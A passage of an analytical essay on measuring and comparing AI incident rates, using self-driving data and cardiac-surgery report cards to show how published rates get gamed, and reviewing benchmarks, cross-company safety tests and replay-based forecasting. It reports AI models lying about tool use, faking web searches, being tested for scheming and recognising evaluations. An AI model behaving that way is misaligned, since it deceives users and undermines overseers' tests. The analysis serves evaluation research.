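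They also argue that experts can learn more from the same press reports than the statistics showed. From the reports, they identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after a crash in October 2023. This would be more convincing if they hadn't already known the industry's history.

### Miles and AI models

Santoro says self-driving is the one area of AI where finding a denominator is largely not a problem. Crashes and miles are both observable, so Santoro thinks regulators can calculate rates and compare them across companies, places and periods. Lin and colleagues are much more doubtful. They argue that calculating a rate from data collected to monitor companies doesn't by itself make the comparison fair.

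California's experience mostly supports Lin and colleagues. The disengagement reports gave miles for every company, but the ranking still failed because the companies counted different events and drove on different roads. Santoro also credits federal reporting with making both crashes and miles observable, but the federal order doesn't supply the miles. Santoro is right, though, that having miles makes a large difference. Waymo's comparison was possible because crashes and miles could be counted in the same places, and the difference it found is too large for most of the likely errors to explain. Lin and colleagues don't estimate the size of the distortions they describe, so their argument is a reason to check a rate rather than dismiss it.

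A developer of AI agents could publish "agent runs per human intervention", but this measure would have the same faults as miles per disengagement. Customers who watch their agents closely would interrupt them more often, so a developer whose customers approve everything without reading it would look safer. A better measure would count events that software can detect using a fixed threshold, such as an agent deleting files outside the folder it was given, much as California now counts hard braking.

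Finding an AI equivalent of the mile is much harder. An odometer measures a mile the same way in every car, and no company can turn one mile into ten by changing its software, but an agent run has no fixed size. Many uses of AI aren't counted at all. For example, Santoro points out that an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes.

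AI developers also lack a human benchmark like the one that made Waymo's study possible. Police forces have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, and governments estimate how far people drive. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often office workers delete the wrong file or send a confidential document to the wrong person. Even with a good unit of exposure, an analyst would struggle to estimate how many incidents a person doing the same work would cause.

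## How published comparisons change behaviour

Companies react to published comparisons, and some reactions improve the figures without improving safety. Apple's self-driving cars appeared to improve about 6,000-fold, mainly because Apple narrowed its definition of a disengagement. The fullest record of such reactions comes from heart surgery. New York began publishing hospitals' adjusted death rates in 1990, other states followed, and researchers have studied doctors' responses ever since. AI developers could respond similarly if customers or regulators started using incident rates to choose between them.

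### Why an average surgeon might refuse a sick patient

New York adjusts its figures for how ill patients were before surgery, so in principle operating on a high-risk patient shouldn't hurt a surgeon's results. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) explains why surgeons may still be tempted to refuse such patients. Doctors know things about a patient that no database records, so they can spot people who are riskier than the formula predicts. Weak surgeons also have reason to prefer healthy patients, because almost any surgeon gets good results with them. Finally, a few unlucky deaths can damage a surgeon's reputation much more than a few lucky survivals improve it.

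Suppose a surgeon of exactly average skill operates on 100 patients a year, and the formula correctly predicts two deaths. Five more patients need surgery. Each has a 20% chance of dying, but the formula predicts only 12% because the database doesn't record how frail they are. If the surgeon accepts all five, the average number of deaths rises to 3 and the predicted number to 2.6. Accepting them therefore raises the surgeon's observed-to-expected ratio from 1 to 1.15, because the formula underestimates their risk.

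### Evidence that doctors avoided risky patients

Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons in 1995, three years after the state began publishing death rates for bypass surgery. Among those who replied, 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists said they had more difficulty finding surgeons for such patients. The surgeons seem to have feared losing business, yet 87% of the cardiologists said the published figures had little or no influence on which surgeons they recommended.

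*Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) describes a survey of New York heart surgeons with a similar result. The survey found that 67% had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year because of the effect on their ratings. They were more likely to refuse such a patient than an equally high-risk patient with a tear in the aorta, for which the state published no surgical results. General caution about dangerous surgery would have affected both groups of patients, so publication is the likelier explanation.

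Cardiologists report the same pressure over angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked heart artery from the inside. *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, 2018) describes a survey that the Boston hospital's researchers sent to 456 cardiologists in Massachusetts and New York. Of those who replied, 65% said they had avoided angioplasties that were medically indicated.

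Surveys of this kind don't measure how many patients surgeons turned away. A surgeon who turned away one patient in 150 would count among the 67%.

Dranove and colleagues tried to measure the effect using the records of Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania after publication with changes in other states over the same years. They followed two groups of elderly patients: those who had bypass surgery, whom surgeons could select, and about 1.8 million who went to hospital with a heart attack, whom hospitals could hardly select because a heart attack is an emergency. To measure illness, they used each patient's hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year.

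After publication, bypass patients in the two states became roughly 4% to 5% healthier on these measures, relative to bypass patients elsewhere. Heart attack patients did not become healthier, but they became slightly more likely to have a bypass, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13%. All the extra operations went to the healthier patients. Sicker patients (those who had been in hospital the year before) had fewer angioplasties and worse results. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis and didn't clearly change in the other. Dranove and colleagues concluded that publication had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

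The rise in heart failure is surprisingly large. Sicker patients lost at most about two operations per 100, so the missed operations could explain the rise only if practically every patient who missed one came back with heart failure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that doctors also delayed treatment and changed care in ways the data don't show. Their measure of illness was also crude. About 70% of heart attack patients had no hospital costs in the previous year, so a fit person and one with untreated diabetes could fall into the same category.

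Later research on angioplasty avoids that measure. Karen Joynt and colleagues compared elderly heart attack patients in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published angioplasty results, with those in seven nearby states that did not. The American College of Cardiology's *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention With Utilization and Outcomes* (2012) reports that doctors performed angioplasty on 37.7% of patients in the publishing states and 42.7% in the others. Among patients with cardiac arrest or cardiogenic shock, the shares were 41.5% and 46.7%.

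Massachusetts started publishing during the study, so its rates before and after can be compared. Beforehand, its doctors treated 40.6% of heart attack patients with angioplasty, close to the 41.8% in states that never published. Afterwards, the rates were 41.1% in Massachusetts and 45.6% in those states. Doctors in Massachusetts used the treatment about as often as before, while doctors in the other states used it more.

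Overall deaths were no higher in the publishing states. Some of the missing procedures may have been futile, and some patients had bypass surgery instead. But a study by Stephen Waldo and colleagues, which included younger patients, found that heart attack patients had higher odds of dying in New York and Massachusetts than in six states that didn't publish. The review by Shahian and colleagues reports that the odds were 21% higher overall, 30% higher for patients who didn't have angioplasty and 29% lower for those who did. A published death rate for angioplasty would have reflected only the lower odds among patients who had it.

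### Upcoding

A hospital can also improve its adjusted results by upcoding, which means recording cases as riskier than before. This raises the expected number of deaths and lowers the observed-to-expected ratio. In 1995, Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported a sudden rise in the risk factors that New York hospitals recorded for bypass patients. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) lists the figures.

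| Recorded condition | Share of patients in 1989 | Share in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Congestive heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Weak pumping by the heart | 18.9% | 22.2% |

Kidney failure among patients can't have become seven times as common in two years. The last condition, the only one that doctors usually diagnose from a measurement, rose least in relative terms, so most of the change probably came from changes in how conditions were recorded.

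The rise doesn't prove that hospitals cheated. State officials replied that they had changed several definitions, that hospitals had recorded too few conditions in 1989, and that the figures settled down afterwards. This seems a fair explanation for much of the rise. However, the officials found that some hospitals had inflated risk factors and some had left out patients who died.

More thorough recording can distort results even if everybody is honest. Medicare began fining hospitals for excess readmissions in 2012, and adjusted readmission rates fell. In 2019, Christopher Ody and colleagues attributed about half of the fall for the conditions the programme covered to new billing standards that let hospitals list up to 25 diagnoses instead of nine or ten. The extra diagnoses made patients look sicker on paper, which raised their predicted readmission rates and so lowered the adjusted rates.

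The share of deaths that British hospitals recorded under palliative care rose steeply between 2006 and 2013, according to *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day Surgical Mortality Metric*. If a mortality formula assigns these patients a high risk of death, recording more of them raises a hospital's predicted deaths and makes its results look better. Some of the rise could reflect better care for the dying, but the paper treats it as gaming.

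### Evidence that publication helped

Edward Hannan and colleagues, who helped run New York's programme, reported in 1994 that the adjusted death rate after bypass surgery had fallen by 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. The crude death rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The rest of the fall in the adjusted rate came from a rise in expected deaths, from 2.62% to 3.54% of patients.

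How much care improved therefore depends on whether patients really became sicker. The improvement was about 41% if they did, but closer to 21% if the whole rise in recorded illness came from changes in recording, and smaller still if surgeons had also turned away the riskiest patients. The state's reply to Green and Wintfeld doesn't support the higher figure, because if hospitals recorded too few conditions in 1989, the expected deaths for that year were too low and the adjusted rate was too high, which makes the later fall look larger than it was.

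In 1998, Eric Peterson and colleagues at Duke University used Medicare data to compare New York with the rest of the country. They found no sign that access to bypass surgery had declined, and results had "improved markedly", according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*. Between 1987 and 1992, the number of elderly New Yorkers having the operation grew by 57%, and patients over 80 rose from 7% to 11% of the total. The share who left the state for surgery was between 12.5% and 14.3% before publication and fell to 11.3% in 1992. If local surgeons had been turning people away, that share should have risen.

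*Cardiac surgery report cards* points out that deaths after heart surgery were falling across the United States at the time, including in states without monitoring. Peterson and colleagues allowed for this and still found that deaths within 30 days fell by about 0.7 percentage points more in New York than elsewhere. But hospitals were also using the data privately to find out what they were doing wrong, so they might have improved without publication.

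Some changes occurred among poorly rated surgeons and hospitals, where publication should have had the most effect. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that 20% of surgeons in the worst-performing quarter stopped doing bypass operations after New York published its results, compared with 5% of the others. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, which examined New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999, found that poorly rated hospitals lost some of their healthier patients to competitors and then improved. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, describe the wider evidence as mostly positive, though the studies vary so much that it is hard to be confident.

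### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Dranove and colleagues showed this by analysing two groups of patients in their own data. Among patients who had bypass surgery, deaths within a year fell by about 1 percentage point relative to other states, similar to what Peterson and colleagues found. Among all heart attack patients, deaths rose by 0.45 points, although chance could explain this. If surgeons operate on healthier people, deaths among surgical patients will fall even if nobody's care improves.

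This doesn't settle the matter in favour of Dranove and colleagues, because heart attack patients made up only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients, and the rest might have benefited. Studies that found no avoidance of risky patients also had evidence about how ill patients were. For example, Hannan and colleagues found that the number of New York bypass patients with at least a 7.5% predicted risk of death grew by 73% between 1990 and 1992. But that figure depends on the same hospital records that Green and Wintfeld questioned. Hospital costs in the previous year are harder to manipulate, but they are much less informative about a patient's heart.

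The reviewers led by Shahian conclude that the evidence of avoidance is stronger for angioplasty than for bypass surgery. This makes sense because surgeons usually have time to discuss a bypass and can send a difficult patient to a colleague, while a cardiologist treating someone in shock has to decide within minutes or hours, often without knowing whether the patient's brain has survived.

The surveys and the reassuring statistics can both be right. If most surgeons each refused one or two patients a year and colleagues accepted some of those, the average risk across a state would barely change, but the patients whom no surgeon accepted would still have lost a chance of treatment.

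### What happened when states changed the rules

In 2006, New York stopped including angioplasty patients in severe cardiogenic shock in its published comparisons. Its cardiologists had treated 83 such patients in 2005, and they treated an average of 139 a year over the next three years, according to the Shahian review. James McCabe and colleagues studied all patients with a heart attack and shock, whether or not they were treated. The share who had angioplasty rose from 30.5% to 39.7%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. After adjustment, the risk of death fell by 24% in New York and 9% in comparison states.

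Not all of this was due to the exclusion. In another study, a shock patient's odds of having angioplasty rose by 50% in New York but by 93% in Michigan, which published no such results. According to Relias Media's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*, New York still treated fewer shock patients than other states, which the researchers took as a sign of lasting caution.

The exclusion removed only 0.25% of procedures in its first three years. Hannan's team had already adjusted for risk and found that many hospitals and doctors did better on shock patients than on others. A study of almost 500,000 bypass operations found that hospitals with the sickest patients had 20% fewer deaths than predicted. So the doctors' fear was largely mistaken, at least on average, but it still affected whom they treated. An AI developer whose managers didn't believe the adjustment was fair might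 likewise refuse difficult users, even if it was fair.

Massachusetts first tried improving the adjustment. The share of its angioplasty patients who were in shock fell from 2.28% in 2003 to 1.29% in 2005. The state then added a "compassionate use" category for patients such as those in a coma or still being resuscitated. About 70% of them died, so a doctor who treated one got credit for taking on a nearly hopeless case. By 2007 the share in shock had risen to 1.7%. Adjusting for these patients has an advantage over excluding them, because they remain in the figures.

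Either change gives hospitals a new label they could misuse, so Massachusetts audited the records. In 2009, committees of doctors accepted 71% of compassionate-use claims. The state also let hospitals exclude patients with exceptional risks that year, but the committee accepted only 7 of 26 such claims.

*Mandatory public reporting of cardiac surgery outcomes* (Shahian, Torchiana and colleagues, 2019) describes similar audits of bypass surgery. Surgeons and data managers from all 14 hospital programmes reviewed the records together. In 2006, hospitals recorded 1.7% of bypass patients as being in shock, and the reviewers reduced this to 0.8%. By 2014, the hospitals' figure was 0.8% and the reviewers' was 0.6%, which suggests hospitals had become more careful about using the label.

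The reviewers also checked operations that hospitals had recorded as a bypass combined with something else, because the state published results only for bypass alone. Each year from 2007 to 2014, they moved between a third and two thirds of these "combined" operations into the published category. Some of the misclassifications were probably honest mistakes, but an auditor who looked only at the published category would have missed them all.

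Reporting by hospital instead of by surgeon is meant to make surgeons less afraid of how a single death will affect the published rate. One extra death raises the rate of a surgeon with 100 patients from 2% to 3%, but that of a hospital with 600 patients only from 2% to 2.2%. Massachusetts published surgeons' results only for operations up to 2010, and hospitals' results for operations up to 2014. There is little direct evidence that the change made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients. Over the whole period from 2003 to 2014, bypass patients in Massachusetts were less likely than patients nationally to be emergencies or in shock, but their overall predicted risk was as high or higher. The researchers called the evidence that surgeons avoided high-risk patients inconclusive.

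If AI developers reported one incident rate for the whole company instead of one for each product, a team with a dangerous agent would have less reason to hide its incidents, but readers couldn't tell that the agent was the problem.

### Six moves open to an AI developer

The table lists six ways a developer could lower a published incident rate without making its systems safer. The last column separates what companies are known to have done from what can only be inferred from their incentives.

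| Move | Trace it would leave | Figure that would expose it | Evidence at AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or shut out high-risk users | Risky use falls at this developer and rises at others | Refusals and closed accounts in each stratum | Documented as a practice; doing it to improve a rate is inferred |
| Leave risky work to customers who build on the API | Incidents appear under customers' names | Use and incidents for each sales channel, including incidents that customers report | Gaps in published usage data are documented; the motive is inferred |
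| Relabel ordinary traffic as high-risk | The high-risk share jumps and its incident rate drops | A fixed sample of old sessions, labelled by the old and new methods | Inferred |
| Search less | Outsiders find a growing share of the incidents | Share of use that monitors cover, and results of tests with planted incidents | Unmonitored use is documented; cutting monitoring to improve a rate is inferred |
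| Narrow the definition | Counts drop on the day the definition changes | Last year's incidents counted under both definitions | Disputed classification is documented; the motive is inferred |
| Pad the exposure with trivial use | Sessions grow much faster than users or revenue | Sessions that a person started, and consequential actions | Inflated usage counts are documented; doing it to improve a rate is inferred |

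There is no public evidence that an AI developer has made any of these moves to improve its ranking. Until now developers have had little reason to, because nobody could compare their rates properly. The documented cases show that the moves are feasible.

A developer can lower its incident rate by turning away high-risk customers. Developer B has 80 million agent sessions and 2,400 agent incidents, or 30 per million. Suppose 4 million of those sessions give the agent access to customers' live databases and cause half of the incidents, a rate of 300 per million. If B turns away the customers who ask for this access, its agent incident rate drops to 15.8 per million, although its remaining agents are no safer than before. An analyst who stratified by database access would see that the rate for the other sessions hadn't changed. But B could still gain by turning away customers whose risk it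 can see and the analyst can't, as surgeons can with patients.

A developer might also use crude signs of risk. After New York began publishing, the gap between white and black patients' use of bypass surgery widened by 2 percentage points compared with other states, and the gap between white and Hispanic patients by 3.4 points. Surgeons may have treated race as a sign of risks that the formula missed. A developer that closed accounts by country or language could similarly shut out many harmless users. This is a reason to publish refusals by user group, where privacy allows. Even then, a developer could manipulate its refusal rate, because a chatbot can give a vague, useless answer that doesn't count as a refusal.

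**Leaving risky work to API customers** can lower a developer's published rate even more. If A moved its 10 million agent sessions to outside firms and published figures only for its own products, its crude rate would fall from 5.8 to 2 per million, though the same model could still cause the same 400 incidents. OpenAI's published figures on how people use ChatGPT already leave out enterprise accounts and its coding agent, though there is no sign that it does so to hide incidents. Developers have good business reasons to sell through an API, and doing so is a problem only when the incidents drop out of the developer's count and no customer has to publish them.

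**Relabelling** is the AI version of upcoding. Suppose A recorded a tenth of its 90 million chats as agent sessions, perhaps because the chatbot had run a web search. At the reference rates used earlier, its expected incidents would rise from 475 to 738, and its observed-to-expected ratio would fall from 1.22 to 0.79, moving it from worse than average to much better. Its incident rate within agent sessions would also fall, from 40 to 22 per million, so an auditor should be suspicious when a developer's share of agent sessions rises while the incident rate within them falls. Anthropic's two ways of measuring coding gave very different shares. Nothing suggests an ulterior motive there, but a developer with two such definitions could choose the one that gave the better ratio.

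**Searching less** can lower a developer's published rate without any false records. If B ran its monitor on half as many agent sessions but still counted every session in the denominator, its published rate would drop from 27 to 13.5 per million. Anthropic accidentally failed to log 133 million contractor exchanges, which shows how large a gap can go unnoticed. Some hospitals similarly left out patients who died, and New York's auditors found the omissions by comparing the hospitals' submissions with other records. An AI auditor could compare a developer's monitoring logs with its billing records, since customers pay for sessions whether or not anyone monitors them.

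A developer can **narrow the definition** of an incident simply by deciding which department handles an event. OpenAI, for example, treated the wiki incident as a research matter. A list of events that the developer considered and decided not to count would help, much as the Massachusetts reviewers learned most from operations outside the published category.

**Padding the exposure** lowers a developer's incident rate because trivial sessions almost never go wrong. If A's software wrote 100 million automatic summaries that nobody asked for, A's crude rate would halve, from 5.8 to 2.9 per million. Google's token counts already include AI that runs on every search, though presumably Google runs it to improve search, not to lower a rate. Analysts can keep such automatic output from distorting a comparison by putting it in its own stratum.

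### When turning a user away reduces harm

Refusal is a normal part of running an AI system safely, so a high refusal rate is not evidence of gaming. What matters is what the person does next. B's excluded database customers had been causing 1,200 incidents. If they all went back to doing the work by hand, without mishap, those 1,200 incidents would disappear. If they all moved to a rival whose agents go wrong 400 times per million sessions, there would be 1,600 incidents instead. In general, turning users away reduces the number of incidents when:

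share who go elsewhere × incident rate elsewhere < the developer's own rate

Here the break-even share is 75%, because 0.75 × 400 = 300. B's published rate improves by the same amount whether the true number of incidents falls to zero or rises by a third. The calculation also leaves out the value of the work. A count of deaths in surgery has the same problem, because a hospital could reduce it to zero by refusing every patient.

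Some encouraging evidence from surgery suggests that publishing results can lead high-risk patients to better providers. In California, hospitals with unusually high death rates took on patients with about 25% lower predicted risk after the state published results, while the average risk across the state stayed the same, probably because sicker patients went to better hospitals. In New York, higher-risk patients also tended to have surgeons with better results. Similarly, customers would benefit if a developer whose agents are bad at handling live databases sent them to a competitor whose agents are good at it.

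But a surgeon who refuses a patient usually refers them to somebody, while a chatbot may end the conversation. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, after lawsuits over the deaths of teenage users. That was probably the right decision for a service that couldn't keep those users safe. The ban's effect on teenagers as a whole depends on how many stopped confiding in chatbots, how many switched to one with weaker safeguards, and how many lied about their age. Character.AI's own incident count doesn't show how many did each.

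The case for refusal is strongest when the user wants to harm other people and has no equally capable alternative. A model should refuse to help make a biological weapon, even if the request might be a student's clumsy question, because the possible harm is so large. Refusal achieves less if another model will readily answer, although it may still slow the attacker down. It is least effective as a safety measure when the risk comes from the user's own situation, as with a suicidal person who has nobody else to talk to. A short reply with a helpline number may help that person less than a conversation would, unless the model handles the conversation badly.

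Medical reviewers have suggested publishing results for everyone with a condition, not just those who had a procedure. Under that rule, a cardiologist who withheld angioplasty from a patient in shock would still be responsible for what happened to the patient. They also suggest that colleagues examine the cases of patients whom doctors turned away. An AI developer could count every conversation with signs of suicidal thoughts, even those the chatbot cut short, and let outside reviewers read a sample of refused requests and closed accounts. The developer usually can't follow people after they leave, so a regulator would have to check whether similar incidents rose at other companies.

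## Testing every developer's model on the same work

An evaluator can avoid risk adjustment by giving every model the same work and counting the failures. This is an experimental form of direct standardisation. The evaluator doesn't have to guess whether developer A's users make riskier requests than developer B's, because both models get identical requests. One grader checks all the answers, so no developer can lower its measured rate by looking less hard for failures.

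A test usually covers only the model, while incidents involve the whole service, including its filters, customers and staff. Tests also tend to be much harder than ordinary use. A test can therefore show which model behaves better in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises in practice.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a set of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The firm published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and the figures for the other three models in October.

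| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Google's models ran at a different setting from the other two companies' models, and one company's "high" may not match another's. These differences probably don't explain a gap as wide as 59% against 11%, but checking would require running each model at several settings.

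GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly, not among all the questions. That denominator differs from model to model even though the questions are the same. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, while another gets 40 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 45. The first model has a hallucination rate of 50% and the second has a rate of 25%, even though the first gave fewer wrong answers.

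We can use the published scores to check whether this happened to Claude and Gemini. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Claude got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, while Gemini got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, about 21% of the answers Claude gave were wrong, compared with 7% of Gemini's. Gemini guesses less by all three measures, although Claude got more questions right.

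A developer could raise its score by training on the questions, so the firm keeps some of them private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This is good evidence against widespread memorising of the public questions, but companies could still be training for this style of test, which would raise scores on both sets equally.

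Results also go out of date quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first and attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate. Within a year, an Anthropic model was guessing on half the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the old and new scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a buyer who remembered that Anthropic's models rarely guessed could easily have been misled.

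### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly in Anthropic's tests, while OpenAI's other three models were more likely to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

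OpenAI (2025) warned that its half was not an exact comparison. For one test, people had searched for conversations that led particular OpenAI models to break their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to the Claude models. The Claude models did better than o3, but a test built from the known weaknesses of one company's models favours the other company's. A fair version would include equal numbers of attacks developed against each model.

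The same problem affected OpenAI's tests for scheming, which put models in 13 situations designed to tempt them into deception. Evaluators had developed almost all of these situations against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. The Claude models might have looked worse if the situations had been developed against them too.

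Making the conditions equal could also make the test less realistic. OpenAI's GPT models accept a "developer message", which contains extra instructions from the business that builds a product on the model. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the developer message out of the comparison. When it was included, o3's score for keeping to its instructions rose above 0.98, and GPT-4.1's rose above 0.75. A customer who used developer messages would therefore have had a safer product than one would expect from the published scores.

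The Claude models refused to answer factual questions up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 gave many more correct answers but also many more wrong ones. On one of the two tests, the ratio of correct to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and both Claude models, so which was safer depended on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. OpenAI had also switched off web browsing. The questions were almost trivial with browsing on, so the test revealed little about ordinary ChatGPT users, who could look things up.

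The companies later discussed a binding version of the exchange. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news item from 华尔街见闻, each company would have had access to the other's released models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contracts stage and then collapsed.

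Government testing has become less certain too. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get access to new models from either company. Outsiders can still test models after release, but by then users have already encountered any faults. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes one free tool for such tests, Petri, which uses AI agents to build test situations for other models.

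### Replaying real conversations

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make tests resemble ordinary use by taking the requests from ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
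2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and use it to measure the rate in the replayed conversations. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, partly by replaying users' conversations with GPT-5.2. They improved the method after GPT-5.4's release but finalized the forecasts before looking at the real rates. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

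| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast for its rate was 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate tripled. The forecast for lying about tools predicted a threefold rise almost exactly.

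Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, changed by at least half 13 times. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7, which is about as good as chance.

Replay had much less of an advantage over assuming that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, it came closer than that assumption to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Replay came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the 9 where they stayed fairly stable. A company that expects a new model to behave like the old one may therefore gain little from the exact forecasts, though it could still learn which behaviours are about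 to get worse.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. The model and its users were the same, so any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the replay software. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real software, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

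### Recognising a test

Models sometimes notice that they are being tested and may behave better because of it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from tests or from real users. It labeled at least 98.9% of ordinary test conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

A model can recognise a test when asked but not think about it otherwise, so the researchers also searched the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.2 wrote about being evaluated in 26.8% of runs in one set of tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. For chats, replay therefore seems to mostly solve the problem of models recognising tests, at least for models whose written reasoning shows when they recognise one.

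Comparing developers requires checking how often each model recognises that it is being tested. If one company's model recognises a test 90% of the time and a rival's only 10%, the test partly measures how well the models recognise tests.

### What a replay leaves out

A replayed conversation stops after one new reply, but real users respond to what a model writes. A small change in a reply's warmth may affect whether someone stops confiding in the model or keeps talking for hours. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their graders looked only at the last reply. Harms that build up over weeks, such as dependence on a chatbot, would not appear in a single reply.

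Users' reactions can also be the best evidence that something went wrong. Sheahan describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran it and complained that all their data was gone. A grader who saw only the reply might well have passed it.

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats, because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original session. Evaluators can't run an untested model on the live systems, as it might do the damage they are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate these systems' responses, based on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used its coding agent.

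At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model a copy of the original code, records of past tool responses, and read-only access to some online services. After that, the imitation was chosen 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable. This is a strong result for coding at one company, but OpenAI had the complete state of its own employees' code, which an outside evaluator would rarely have for a customer's systems.

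Replaying conversations can also miss very rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. Evaluators can replay more of the conversations that look dangerous and correct for the oversampling, but they have to know what dangerous conversations look like.

### One set of conversations for every developer

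OpenAI's replays compare its new models with its old ones. To compare companies, an evaluator would have to replay the same conversations with every company's models. Real conversations are private, so the companies usually can't share them with outsiders, as OpenAI acknowledges.

Williams and colleagues tried replacing private conversations with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations to each of three OpenAI models. On average, the rates they measured differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the model with the lower WildChat rate also had the lower real rate.

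That is better than chance, but not by enough to justify ranking developers. The true rates of A's and B's agents differ by a factor of 1.33, far less than the typical error. The error would cancel out if it affected both models equally, but nobody has checked whether it does for models from different companies. WildChat also contains old ChatGPT conversations, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than others, and it is of little use for comparing agents.

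Outsiders also can't see a model's full private reasoning, which helps a grader spot deception. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although chance could explain the increase.

A neutral evaluator could collect recent conversations from several companies, with users' consent, and replay the pooled set on all their models. People choose a chatbot partly for what it is good at, so each model would still be tested on some requests that its own users rarely make. The evaluator should publish results for each kind of request so that readers can weight them by their own mix of requests.

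### Anthropic's re-creation of its own incident

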